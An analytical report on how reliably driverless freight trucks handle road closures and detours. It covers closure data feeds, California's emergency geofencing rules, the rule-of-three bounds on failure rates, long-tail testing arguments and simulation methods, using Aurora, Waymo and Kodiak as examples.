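Road agencies publish many closures through 511 services. Some also use the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common US format that gives the location of roadworks, the lanes affected and the start and end times. The format can also show whether someone has verified those times, which is useful because, as Li warned, work zones "can pop up and disappear without notice".

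Driverless vehicles can still enter roadworks that were planned in advance, as Waymo's cars did in Phoenix. A published schedule helps only if the company sees it and the vehicle acts on it. It is hard to find public tests of how complete and prompt closure feeds are on driverless freight routes.

A fleet can fill some of the gaps itself, because the first truck to find a closure can warn the rest. In the earlier example of a 100-truck fleet, about 17 trucks reach a four-hour closure. If the first one reports it correctly, most of the others can change their plans. But a small fleet gains little from this. Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December 2025, so the next truck on a route could have been hours behind, and the closure might have ended before it arrived.

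In Japan, part of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, southwest of Tokyo, has a night-time priority lane for automated trucks, with roadside equipment to warn them of crashes, roadworks and fallen objects ahead. Awan (2025) reports in *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* that Tier IV, which develops self-driving software, had completed test runs in the lane by May 2025. Such a system could detect a hazard before the first truck arrives, but only on stretches with the equipment. Results showing how often warnings changed what trucks did are hard to find.

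### What a check before departure misses

Even perfect information at departure covers only closures that have already begun or been scheduled. To estimate how much this leaves out, suppose that unplanned closures are spread evenly along the route and over time, that each lasts *D* hours, and that the truck drives nonstop at *v* miles an hour.

1. The truck reaches a point *x* miles from the start *x* / *v* hours after it leaves.
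2. It meets a closure there if the closure began within the *D* hours before it arrives.
3. Of those *D* hours, the last *x* / *v* come after departure. If the drive to that point takes longer than *D*, all of them do.
4. The share of closures met at that point that began after departure is therefore *x* / (*v* × *D*), up to a maximum of 100%.

With four-hour closures and a speed of 65 mph, *v* × *D* is 260 miles. The share rises steadily from zero at the start of the route to 100% at mile 260, and stays there.

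A 240-mile route, about the distance from Dallas to Houston, ends before mile 260. The share at its far end is 240 / 260, or 92%, and the average over the whole route is half that, or 46%.

On a 1,000-mile route, the share averages 50% over the first 260 miles, which is equivalent to 130 miles at 100%. The other 740 miles are at 100%, so the overall share is (130 + 740) / 1,000, or 87%.

The result depends strongly on how long the closures last:

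| Route length | One-hour closures | Four-hour closures | 12-hour closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 miles | 46% | 12% | 4% |
| 240 miles | 86% | 46% | 15% |
| 600 miles | 95% | 78% | 38% |
| 1,000 miles | 97% | 87% | 61% |

A check before departure helps most with long closures, which also cause the most delay. It does little about short ones, but a truck that meets one may only have to wait in the queue.

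The longest route in the table is realistic. Aurora's lane between Fort Worth and Phoenix is over 1,000 miles long and takes more than 15 hours to drive, according to Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments* (2025). Much of the lane's appeal is that driverless trucks aren't subject to the 11-hour limit on human drivers, but the longer a truck runs without stopping, the more out of date its departure check becomes.

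Holding every truck until its whole route is clear would cause many pointless delays. Under the same assumptions, 87% of the four-hour closures in force when a truck leaves on a 1,000-mile trip will have ended before the truck reaches them. The operator should usually let a truck leave despite a crash 800 miles away and check again later.

### Checking again on the way

Live updates help much more than a single check at departure. Suppose exits are six miles apart, so a closure is on average three miles past the last exit, and news of it takes ten minutes to reach the truck. The truck covers those three miles in just under three minutes, so it misses that exit only if the closure began less than about 13 minutes before the truck reaches it. For a four-hour closure, the chance of this is about 5%. If the news takes half an hour, the chance is about 14%.

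These figures suggest that planning can prevent most cases in which a truck gets trapped. But the truck still needs somewhere to go when it leaves the highway, such as a truck stop with free spaces or another road where it can drive legally and safely.

Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said the company was adding "real-time dynamic rerouting" to its driverless network. The letter doesn't explain whether a truck could switch to local roads or only to other highways that Aurora has validated. The same software release was supposed to handle more severe rain and the "full spectrum" of complex construction on Aurora's highway routes. If it does, the trucks should have fewer work zones to avoid. Aurora has not published results for either feature at actual closures.

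### Preparing another way round

Another interstate is the easiest alternative for an ADS, but it may be no faster than waiting. If I-45 closes, a truck could drive from Dallas to Houston through San Antonio, but the trip would be about 470 miles instead of 240 and take about three and a half hours longer. A truck that arrives at a random moment during a four-hour closure waits two hours on average, so the longer route would usually lose time. It makes more sense when a bridge failure will close the highway for days.

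Local detours are shorter, but an operator would need many of them. Iowa's Plan 2614 uses 18 miles of other roads to get around six miles of interstate. At that ratio, detours for a 1,000-mile route would cover 3,000 miles. The total would be lower in much of Texas because of its frontage roads, and higher in remote parts of Arizona.

One mapping vehicle could drive 3,000 miles in 100 hours at 30 mph, but testing takes longer. Aurora validated driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of starting supervised ones. That is fast for a route of over 400 miles, but most of it is interstate, which resembles the roads its trucks already drove. A county road with tight turns and oncoming traffic may need more testing per mile, and someone has to keep checking that its bridges and weight limits haven't changed.

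An operator could start by preparing detours around places that close often, such as the Lordsburg Playa, and detours that the authorities have used before. This would cover a useful share of closures and cost much less than preparing every detour. The police might still choose a different road, or the storm that closed the highway might close the detour too.

### California's emergency messages

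California lets emergency officials order driverless fleets to stay out of an area. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, an official can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies the area and sets how long vehicles must avoid it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The law took effect on July 1, 2026. It applies to heavy trucks as well as robotaxis, but only when no human operator is in the vehicle.

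The two-minute limit is for sending the instruction, not for clearing the area. A truck at 65 mph travels about 2.2 miles in that time and may still be several miles from an exit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says any driverless vehicle already inside the zone must leave it, which a truck stuck in a queue can't do. The instructions should work better for vehicles still far away. During a wildfire, for example, they could keep an empty robotaxi from driving towards an evacuation.

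Officials also have to set the system up beforehand. When an agency gives notice that it wants to send messages, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information, so a small county that waits until a fire starts will be too late.

The law defines an emergency as something sudden and unexpected, so scheduled roadworks wouldn't normally qualify. The messages would therefore have done little to keep Waymo's cars out of planned freeway work zones.

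A warning to avoid one road also doesn't permit the truck to use another. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an "alternate route" as a temporary route that the highway patrol, the state transportation department or local authorities choose in an emergency. The route may include roads that some large trucks normally can't legally use. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that officials may need to send driverless trucks off the freeway onto an alternate route, even if it is outside the trucks' normal route.

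This could conflict with another part of the rules. The April 2025 draft of California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) required developers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside their disclosed ODD. Under that wording, an officer could direct a truck onto a road where its ADS cannot drive, and the truck would have to wait for a human driver.

California also restricts which detours a developer can prepare. Heavy driverless trucks may use local roads with limits of 25 mph or less only on a "direct route" between places such as freight hubs, customers' sites and fuel stations. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the aim is to keep the trucks away from homes, schools and city centres where possible. The definition of a direct route allows for detours required for safety, so a police-ordered detour might qualify, but a shortcut around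 a traffic jam probably wouldn't. But the department dropped a plan to make developers submit every route, which should make it easier to add detours on faster roads.

It will take time to learn how well these rules work for trucks. In August 2026, California had only just begun to permit heavy-truck testing, and the Teamsters union was suing the department over the regulations (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Before applying to run a commercial service, a developer must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. The driverless requirement alone is more than Aurora's total driverless mileage as of June.

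### Sending a driver along

An operator can also put a person in the truck when trouble seems likely. Soon after its 2025 launch, Aurora had observers ride in the back of the cab on trips when it expected bad weather, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*. If the truck pulled over, the observer could switch it to manual and finish the trip.

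Putting a driver on board works well when a storm is forecast, because the truck needs no new abilities and the driver is already there when it stops. But nobody can forecast a crash, and a company that put a driver on 40% of its trips would lose much of the labour saving that makes driverless freight attractive.

By July, Aurora (2026) was running its second-generation trucks with nobody behind the wheel. A company running such trucks could station relief drivers near a storm's expected path. This would cost less than putting a driver in every cab, but some trucks would have to wait for hours.

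### What waiting costs

Aurora reported 100% on-time performance in 2025, although weather constrained its Texas operations 40% of the time that year. The figures can both be true if Aurora set delivery times around the forecast, used human drivers on bad days or counted only the loads it sent out driverless. Aurora doesn't define "on time" in its shareholder letters or say how many loads it cancelled or moved to other trucks. Without that information, the on-time record is weak evidence of how often a customer can get a driverless truck on the day it wants one.

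Spare time between trips also makes it easier to stay on schedule. Aurora's driverless trucks for the freight carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week. At 65 mph, that is about 62 hours of driving, which leaves roughly 60% of the week. Loading, inspection and refueling take up some of that time, but the trucks can probably still absorb a few hours' delay between trips.

Aurora wants to use its trucks much more heavily. It plans for trucks to haul sand for the logistics company Detmar for over 20 hours a day, leaving less than four hours spare. If a storm stopped one of these trucks for 12 hours, the truck would need at least three days to catch up, even if none of the spare time went to maintenance.

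Keeping a truck idle is also expensive, because its purchase price, insurance and other fixed costs are spread over fewer miles. Losing 40% of its working hours raises the fixed cost per mile by two-thirds. Human-driven trucks also stop for severe storms, so the fair measure is the extra time a driverless truck loses, which nobody appears to have published.

A delay of a few hours may hardly matter for a trailer of paper towels, but it may matter a great deal for freight that is sensitive to time and temperature, such as the berries Aurora's customer Hirschbach carries for Driscoll's. An operator could send urgent loads with human drivers on risky days, but only if enough drivers are available.

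Shortages are likely because weather limits stop many trucks at once. If a fleet of 100 trucks makes 200 trips a day, a 12-hour hold delays about 100 loads. When the storm passes, the trucks all leave at about the same time and compete for the same loading docks. Shortages would be worse if several companies had similar limits, because their customers would all look for human drivers on the same day.

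A taxi company can often restrict its routes and stay in business. After California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, Waymo's cars continued to make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to Popa. A long-haul truck can't do the same, because the freeway is most of its route. California's regulators can also impose limits on weather, speed and location, so a freight company there could lose a route even if it considered the route safe.

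### Short, repeated routes

Planning ahead works better on the short routes that Gatik favours. One of its early driverless services, for Walmart in Arkansas, ran about seven miles between a warehouse and a store. If a truck averaged 30 mph on such a route, only about 3% of the four-hour closures it met would have begun after it left. The developer could also map every sensible detour, and a relief driver could reach a stranded truck within minutes.

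A short route doesn't reduce the number of closures per mile. If closures are equally common on both routes, a truck that makes 100 ten-mile trips should meet about as many as one that makes a single 1,000-mile trip. But the operator can check the road before each of the short trips, and only once before the long one leaves.

Aurora's sand run for Detmar falls in between. It is 60 miles long, with 80% of the distance on I-20, so about 12% of four-hour closures would begin after departure. But all the trucks use the same highway, so a long closure could stop the whole service unless Aurora has validated another route to the mine. Comparing Gatik's reliability with Aurora's would show how much a short route helps in practice, but published figures for Gatik's uptime or cancelled trips are hard to find.

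## How could reliability in such rare events be shown?

The most direct evidence would be a count of the closures that driverless trucks have encountered, with the outcome of each. Total mileage is a poor substitute because almost all of it comes from open road. At the illustrative closure rate used earlier, the nearly 440,000 driverless miles that Aurora (2026) had completed by the end of June would have included only about 42 closures. Even if the trucks had handled all 42 correctly, they could still fail at one closure in 14 over the long run. Actual counts of closures and their outcomes are hard to find for any driverless truck.

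### The rule of three

A developer has to define failures before counting them, and count safety failures separately from failures to complete the trip. A dangerous act should count as a safety failure even if nobody is hurt. As Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." By this standard, every Waymo car that drove into a coned-off freeway lane had a safety failure, whether or not it came near a worker.

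Suppose a truck fails at each closure with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

If the true rate were any higher, the truck would have had at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly

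*p* = 3 / *n*.

This is called the rule of three. To apply it to Aurora's mileage, suppose every trip is 240 miles long and has a 2.3% chance of encountering a closure:

1. 440,000 miles is about 1,830 trips.
2. At 2.3% per trip, the trucks encounter about 42 closures.
3. With no failures, the upper bound is 3 / 42, or about 7%.

The table gives the exact bound for other numbers of encounters.

| Closures encountered without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Driverless miles needed |
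|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 104,000 |
| 42 | 7% | 440,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3.1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 31 million |

The 7% is an upper bound on the trucks' failure rate. The true rate could be zero, but a bound that high is not reassuring. At a 7% failure rate, the earlier fleet of 100 trucks, with its 1,670 encounters a year, would fail about 120 times annually, compared with once or twice at a rate of one failure in 1,000 encounters.

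Aurora has driven more miles since June, but even doubling the mileage would only halve the upper bound on its failure rate. A single failure would also increase the mileage needed. With one failure on record, Aurora would need about 4,740 encounters, or 49 million miles, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed closure rate. If only one trip in 1,000 encountered a closure, 440,000 miles would include about two closures, and the bound would be 78%. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would then take 720 million failure-free miles.

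In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar calculation for traffic deaths. They found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of US drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

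By comparison, Aurora could cover 31 million miles in 39 weeks if it had 200 trucks and each drove 4,000 miles a week, about what its trucks for Werner average.

### Why the real evidence would be weaker

The 39-week figure assumes that every encounter is an independent test, which is wrong if trucks with the same software repeat each other's mistakes. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman makes the same point about power cuts and adds that even if 98% of vehicles respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has a lot of cars in trouble (20 at that rate).

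In the earlier example, a four-hour closure affects about 17 trucks from a fleet of 100, so 3,000 encounters would come from about 176 closures. If all the trucks at a given closure did the same thing, the encounters would count as only about 176 independent tests, and the bound would be 1.7% instead of 0.1%.

Software updates weaken the evidence too. If a release changes how the truck responds to cones, earlier encounters with cones no longer show how the current system performs, even if the new software is better. A developer could keep counting those encounters if it replayed them with the new software, but the results would then depend on how accurate the simulator is.

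Aurora's existing miles also have weaknesses as evidence because many were driven with an observer in the cab and the company avoided some bad weather. The trucks may therefore have encountered fewer closures than the formula predicts, and easier ones.

The collision record has the same problem. Aurora reported no collisions attributed to its system in 250,000 driverless miles. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 83,000 miles. Most of those miles were probably on open road, so even a much longer record could leave the risk at closures almost unknown.

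### The long-tail argument

Even a large number of encounters might not cover the kinds of disruption that matter most. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that rare surprises could defeat a simple "drive/fail/fix" process, in which a developer drives until something goes wrong, fixes it and drives on. If there are many kinds of surprise and each is very rare, fixing the ones already seen leaves most of the risk in place.

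Consider two imaginary highways. A truck encounters a dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles on both, but one highway has far more kinds.

| | Highway with few kinds | Highway with many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Surprises in the first million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different kinds seen | All 10 | About 100 |
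| Risk left after fixing every kind seen | Almost none | 99% |

On the second highway, the trucks would have to drive 300 million miles to see 95% of the kinds. A real highway presumably has a mixture. If half the risk came from each list, fixing failures would cut the risk by almost half in the first million miles, and then progress would nearly stop. A developer could easily assume, wrongly, that the early rate of improvement would continue.

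Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about one in 292 million, so a million tickets have only a 0.3% chance of including a winner. Someone who studied those tickets would probably never learn about the most important outcome.

A surprise may also be a new combination of ordinary things. In one of Koopman's examples, a person is touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Closures vary in many such details, including the type of barrier and the position of the police car. Ten details with four variants each can combine in more than a million ways.

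### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that every kind of surprise needs its own fix. Suppose instead that each fix on the second highway also works for 99 related kinds. The 10,000 kinds then form 100 families, and a truck encounters each family about once per million miles. Fixing what the trucks found in the first million miles would remove about 63% of the risk instead of 1%. Aurora's rule of treating a line of cones as a wall is such a fix, because it works for many arrangements of cones.

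Many surprises also don't need a special response. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of someone carrying a disco ball down the street (Tech Brew, 2026). The sight may be new to the car, but the car should be fine if it gives the person the usual space.

A safe general response to unfamiliar dangers would weaken the argument further. If a truck recognised 90% of such dangers and handled those safely by slowing down, stopping or asking for help, the developer would not need to have seen them before. But Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so they may not ask for help. He regards remote assistants as essential for now, and considers the industry's reliance on them an admission that it can't train its systems for every situation.

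If driverless cars rely on remote assistants in these events, a reliability test has to include the assistants. Koopman gives the example of a car that passes a "road closed" sign and asks for help a quarter of a mile later. The assistant's live view no longer shows the sign, so the assistant may tell the car to drive on. A test of the driving software alone would miss this error.

Koopman's definition of an edge case is too broad to explain every failure. It includes anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common in the world. He adds that any mistake by the vehicle, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case, so no failure could count against the theory that edge cases explain failures. Construction zones are not rare, and Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes after the company knew about the problem.

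His separate warning that retraining may not work fits those failures better. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes a bad habit harder to remove, though he calls this speculation. He also thinks that catching enough edge cases for acceptable safety is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. That is a personal judgment, and recent rapid progress in AI is a reason to doubt it. The long-tail argument is much stronger as a reason to distrust a short record without failures than as a forecast.

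### How Aurora looks for unknown dangers

Aurora sorts scenarios by whether its engineers know about them and whether its system can handle them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A disabled vehicle on the shoulder, which the trucks pass every day | Icy roads, which Aurora avoids |
| **Unknown** | A helicopter landing on the highway, which Aurora predicts its truck would steer around | An oversized load such as a windmill blade, if nobody had thought of it |

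Aurora's engineers look for unknown dangers through brainstorming, simulation and driving on roads and test tracks. When they find one, they change the system or keep the trucks away from it. This approach is sensible, but it can't show how many unknown dangers remain.

The Good–Turing method roughly estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a developer sorted 200 closures into kinds and 30 kinds had appeared only once, the next closure would have about a 15% chance of being new. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the kinds, but a falling estimate would be some evidence that new kinds were running out.

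**Simulated variants.** Varying the details of a simulated event, such as a vehicle's position or speed, can show whether a success depended on luck and whether new software has made the truck drive worse. This method works less well for testing recognition, which was one of the things Waymo's cars got wrong. Most of Aurora's perception tests use recordings from real roads, and the company has few recordings of events its trucks have rarely encountered.

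**Track tests** use real sensors, brakes and tires without putting the public at risk. Just as Aurora stages a person lying in a lane, a developer could stage a detour, with an actor directing traffic and a barrier across the expected route. But 3,000 successful runs through one staged detour would mainly show that the truck can handle that detour, because the runs would not be independent samples of what police and road crews do.

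**Reconstructed crashes.** Aurora simulated 29 fatal crashes to test whether its system would repeat certain human mistakes. Even if the simulations were accurate and the crashes were a random sample of similar ones, preventing all 29 would, by the rule of three, leave an upper bound of about 10% on the share of such crashes the system would fail to prevent.

The crash set does not test detours, for several reasons:

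- It includes only events that killed someone, so a truck that blocked a lane for three hours or took a wrong turn would not appear unless a fatal crash followed.
- The initiating drivers were human, while an ADS may make mistakes that people rarely make.
- The crashes happened on the Dallas–Houston route, whereas a detour may use roads miles away from it.
- A crash reconstruction concentrates on the moments before impact, but a failure on a detour may begin with a sign the truck missed ten minutes earlier.

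Aurora also tracks safety indicators that don't require a crash, such as hard braking, reaction times and the distance its trucks keep from other road users. At closures, an especially useful indicator would be the distance at which a truck recognises that the road is blocked. If a truck stops safely at 42 closures but recognises most of them with only a few metres to spare, it has a problem that wouldn't show up in a count of failures.

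### What a completed safety case shows

Aurora checks each safety requirement by testing. If a requirement doesn't pass, the company's Safety Review Board can have the risk removed, have it reduced, or accept it. A completed safety case can therefore still leave some known weaknesses. That is reasonable, since no vehicle is free of risk, but outsiders need to know which risks the board accepted.

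Kodiak's driverless long-haul safety case was 93% complete in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). This percentage measures progress on the argument and its evidence, not the truck's safety or the share of closures it would handle, and the remaining 7% could be the hardest part.

An outside audit has similar limits. In 2024, the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD spent two months reviewing Aurora's documents and interviewing its staff. It found that Aurora's safety management system was effective and went beyond industry guidance. This is useful evidence that the company takes reports of problems seriously, but the audit did not examine how its trucks behaved at road closures.

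### Making simulation count rare failures

Simulation can estimate the rate of rare failures, but ordinary random testing is inefficient. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the risk-management company DNV, gives the example of one vehicle following another. Most combinations of speed and distance are safe, but near the limit of what is safe, a sudden stop by the leading vehicle causes a collision. Random tests may use nearly all their runs on safe combinations.

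A standard solution is importance sampling. The developer tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. For *N* tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1 / *N*) × Σ *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *f* is 1 if situation *x*<sub>*i*</sub> ends in failure and 0 otherwise, *p* is how often the situation occurs on the road, and *q* is how often the developer tests it.

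Suppose dangerous combinations make up one situation in 100,000, but a developer makes them half of 1,000 tests. Each dangerous test gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. If 100 of these tests end in a collision, the estimated rate is two collisions in a million situations. A developer testing at random would need 500,000 tests to expect one collision.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the developer has misjudged where the danger is. In this example, each supposedly safe test has a weight of about 2, so one collision among them would raise the estimate a thousandfold, to about 0.2%. A developer that happened not to run that test would report the much lower figure with too much confidence.

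*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that searches for failures and estimates their probability. This helps when nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous, but the method can find only failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulator doesn't include police officers, for example, the method can't find that a truck ignores their hand signals.

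Generative AI could add more varied scenes. Koopman expects it to help with some unusual combinations but not to solve the problem, because it too learns from statistical patterns. The recent driving benchmarks with unfamiliar events are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often those events happen on a freight route.

The simulator must also be tested against reality. Suppose it correctly reproduced what a truck did at 42 real closures. By the rule of three, it could still be wrong at up to 7% of similar closures. A simulated failure rate of one in a million would mean little, because the possible error in the simulator would be far larger. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by checking parts of the simulator separately, such as comparing its braking with track tests or its lidar with tests in artificial rain. They still have to show that the parts work together in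 closures nobody has staged.

Planned roadworks are a good opportunity to test a simulator's predictions. A developer could simulate its trucks passing the work near Bowie on I-10, publish the predictions, and then compare them with what the trucks do. This would be more convincing than adjusting a simulator until it matched a past event. Such comparisons are hard to find in published work on driverless trucks.

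### What public records leave out

Current reporting rules produce more information about crashes than about closures. Aurora reports crash information to federal and state regulators, partly under a standing order from NHTSA. Those reports may not include a truck that blocks a lane for two hours without a collision, and they would not include one that handled a difficult detour perfectly.

Each of the other main public records covers only part of the problem:

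| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall filings | Known defects and examples of failures | How many closures the vehicles handled correctly |
| Companies' mileage totals | Distance driven | How many closures the vehicles encountered |
| On-time figures | Whether deliveries met their schedules | Trips cancelled or rescheduled before departure |
| Warning-beacon reports under the FMCSA waivers | When, where and why trucks stopped on the road or shoulder | Closures that trucks passed without stopping |

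The beacon reports may be the closest thing to a record of how trucks behave when they cannot continue. They would be more useful if they included whether a remote specialist helped and how long the truck waited for that help.

California publishes more data on robotaxis. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. This count doesn't show how many cars encountered a closure or what they did there.

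Passengers have filled some of the gaps by filming or describing what happened to them, as in Atlanta and San Francisco. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, according to Hubbard. Driverless freight trucks normally have no witness aboard, so the public depends even more on what their operators choose or are required to report.

Developers should already have much of the data needed to show reliability. Aurora's trucks record sensor data and the driving system's state, and they send their location and observations to the command center. Each time a truck reached a closure, a company could publish the software version, the type of closure, whether the truck recognised it in time, any remote help, any unsafe act, and whether the truck completed the trip. The company would also need to identify trucks that reached the same closure, so that readers did not count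 them as independent tests.

Even a short record would then be informative. Suppose a company reported 300 separate closures with no unsafe acts, but 30 of them ended with the truck waiting for a human driver. Readers could put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of unsafe acts per closure, and estimate that trucks needed a driver to continue in about 10% of closures.
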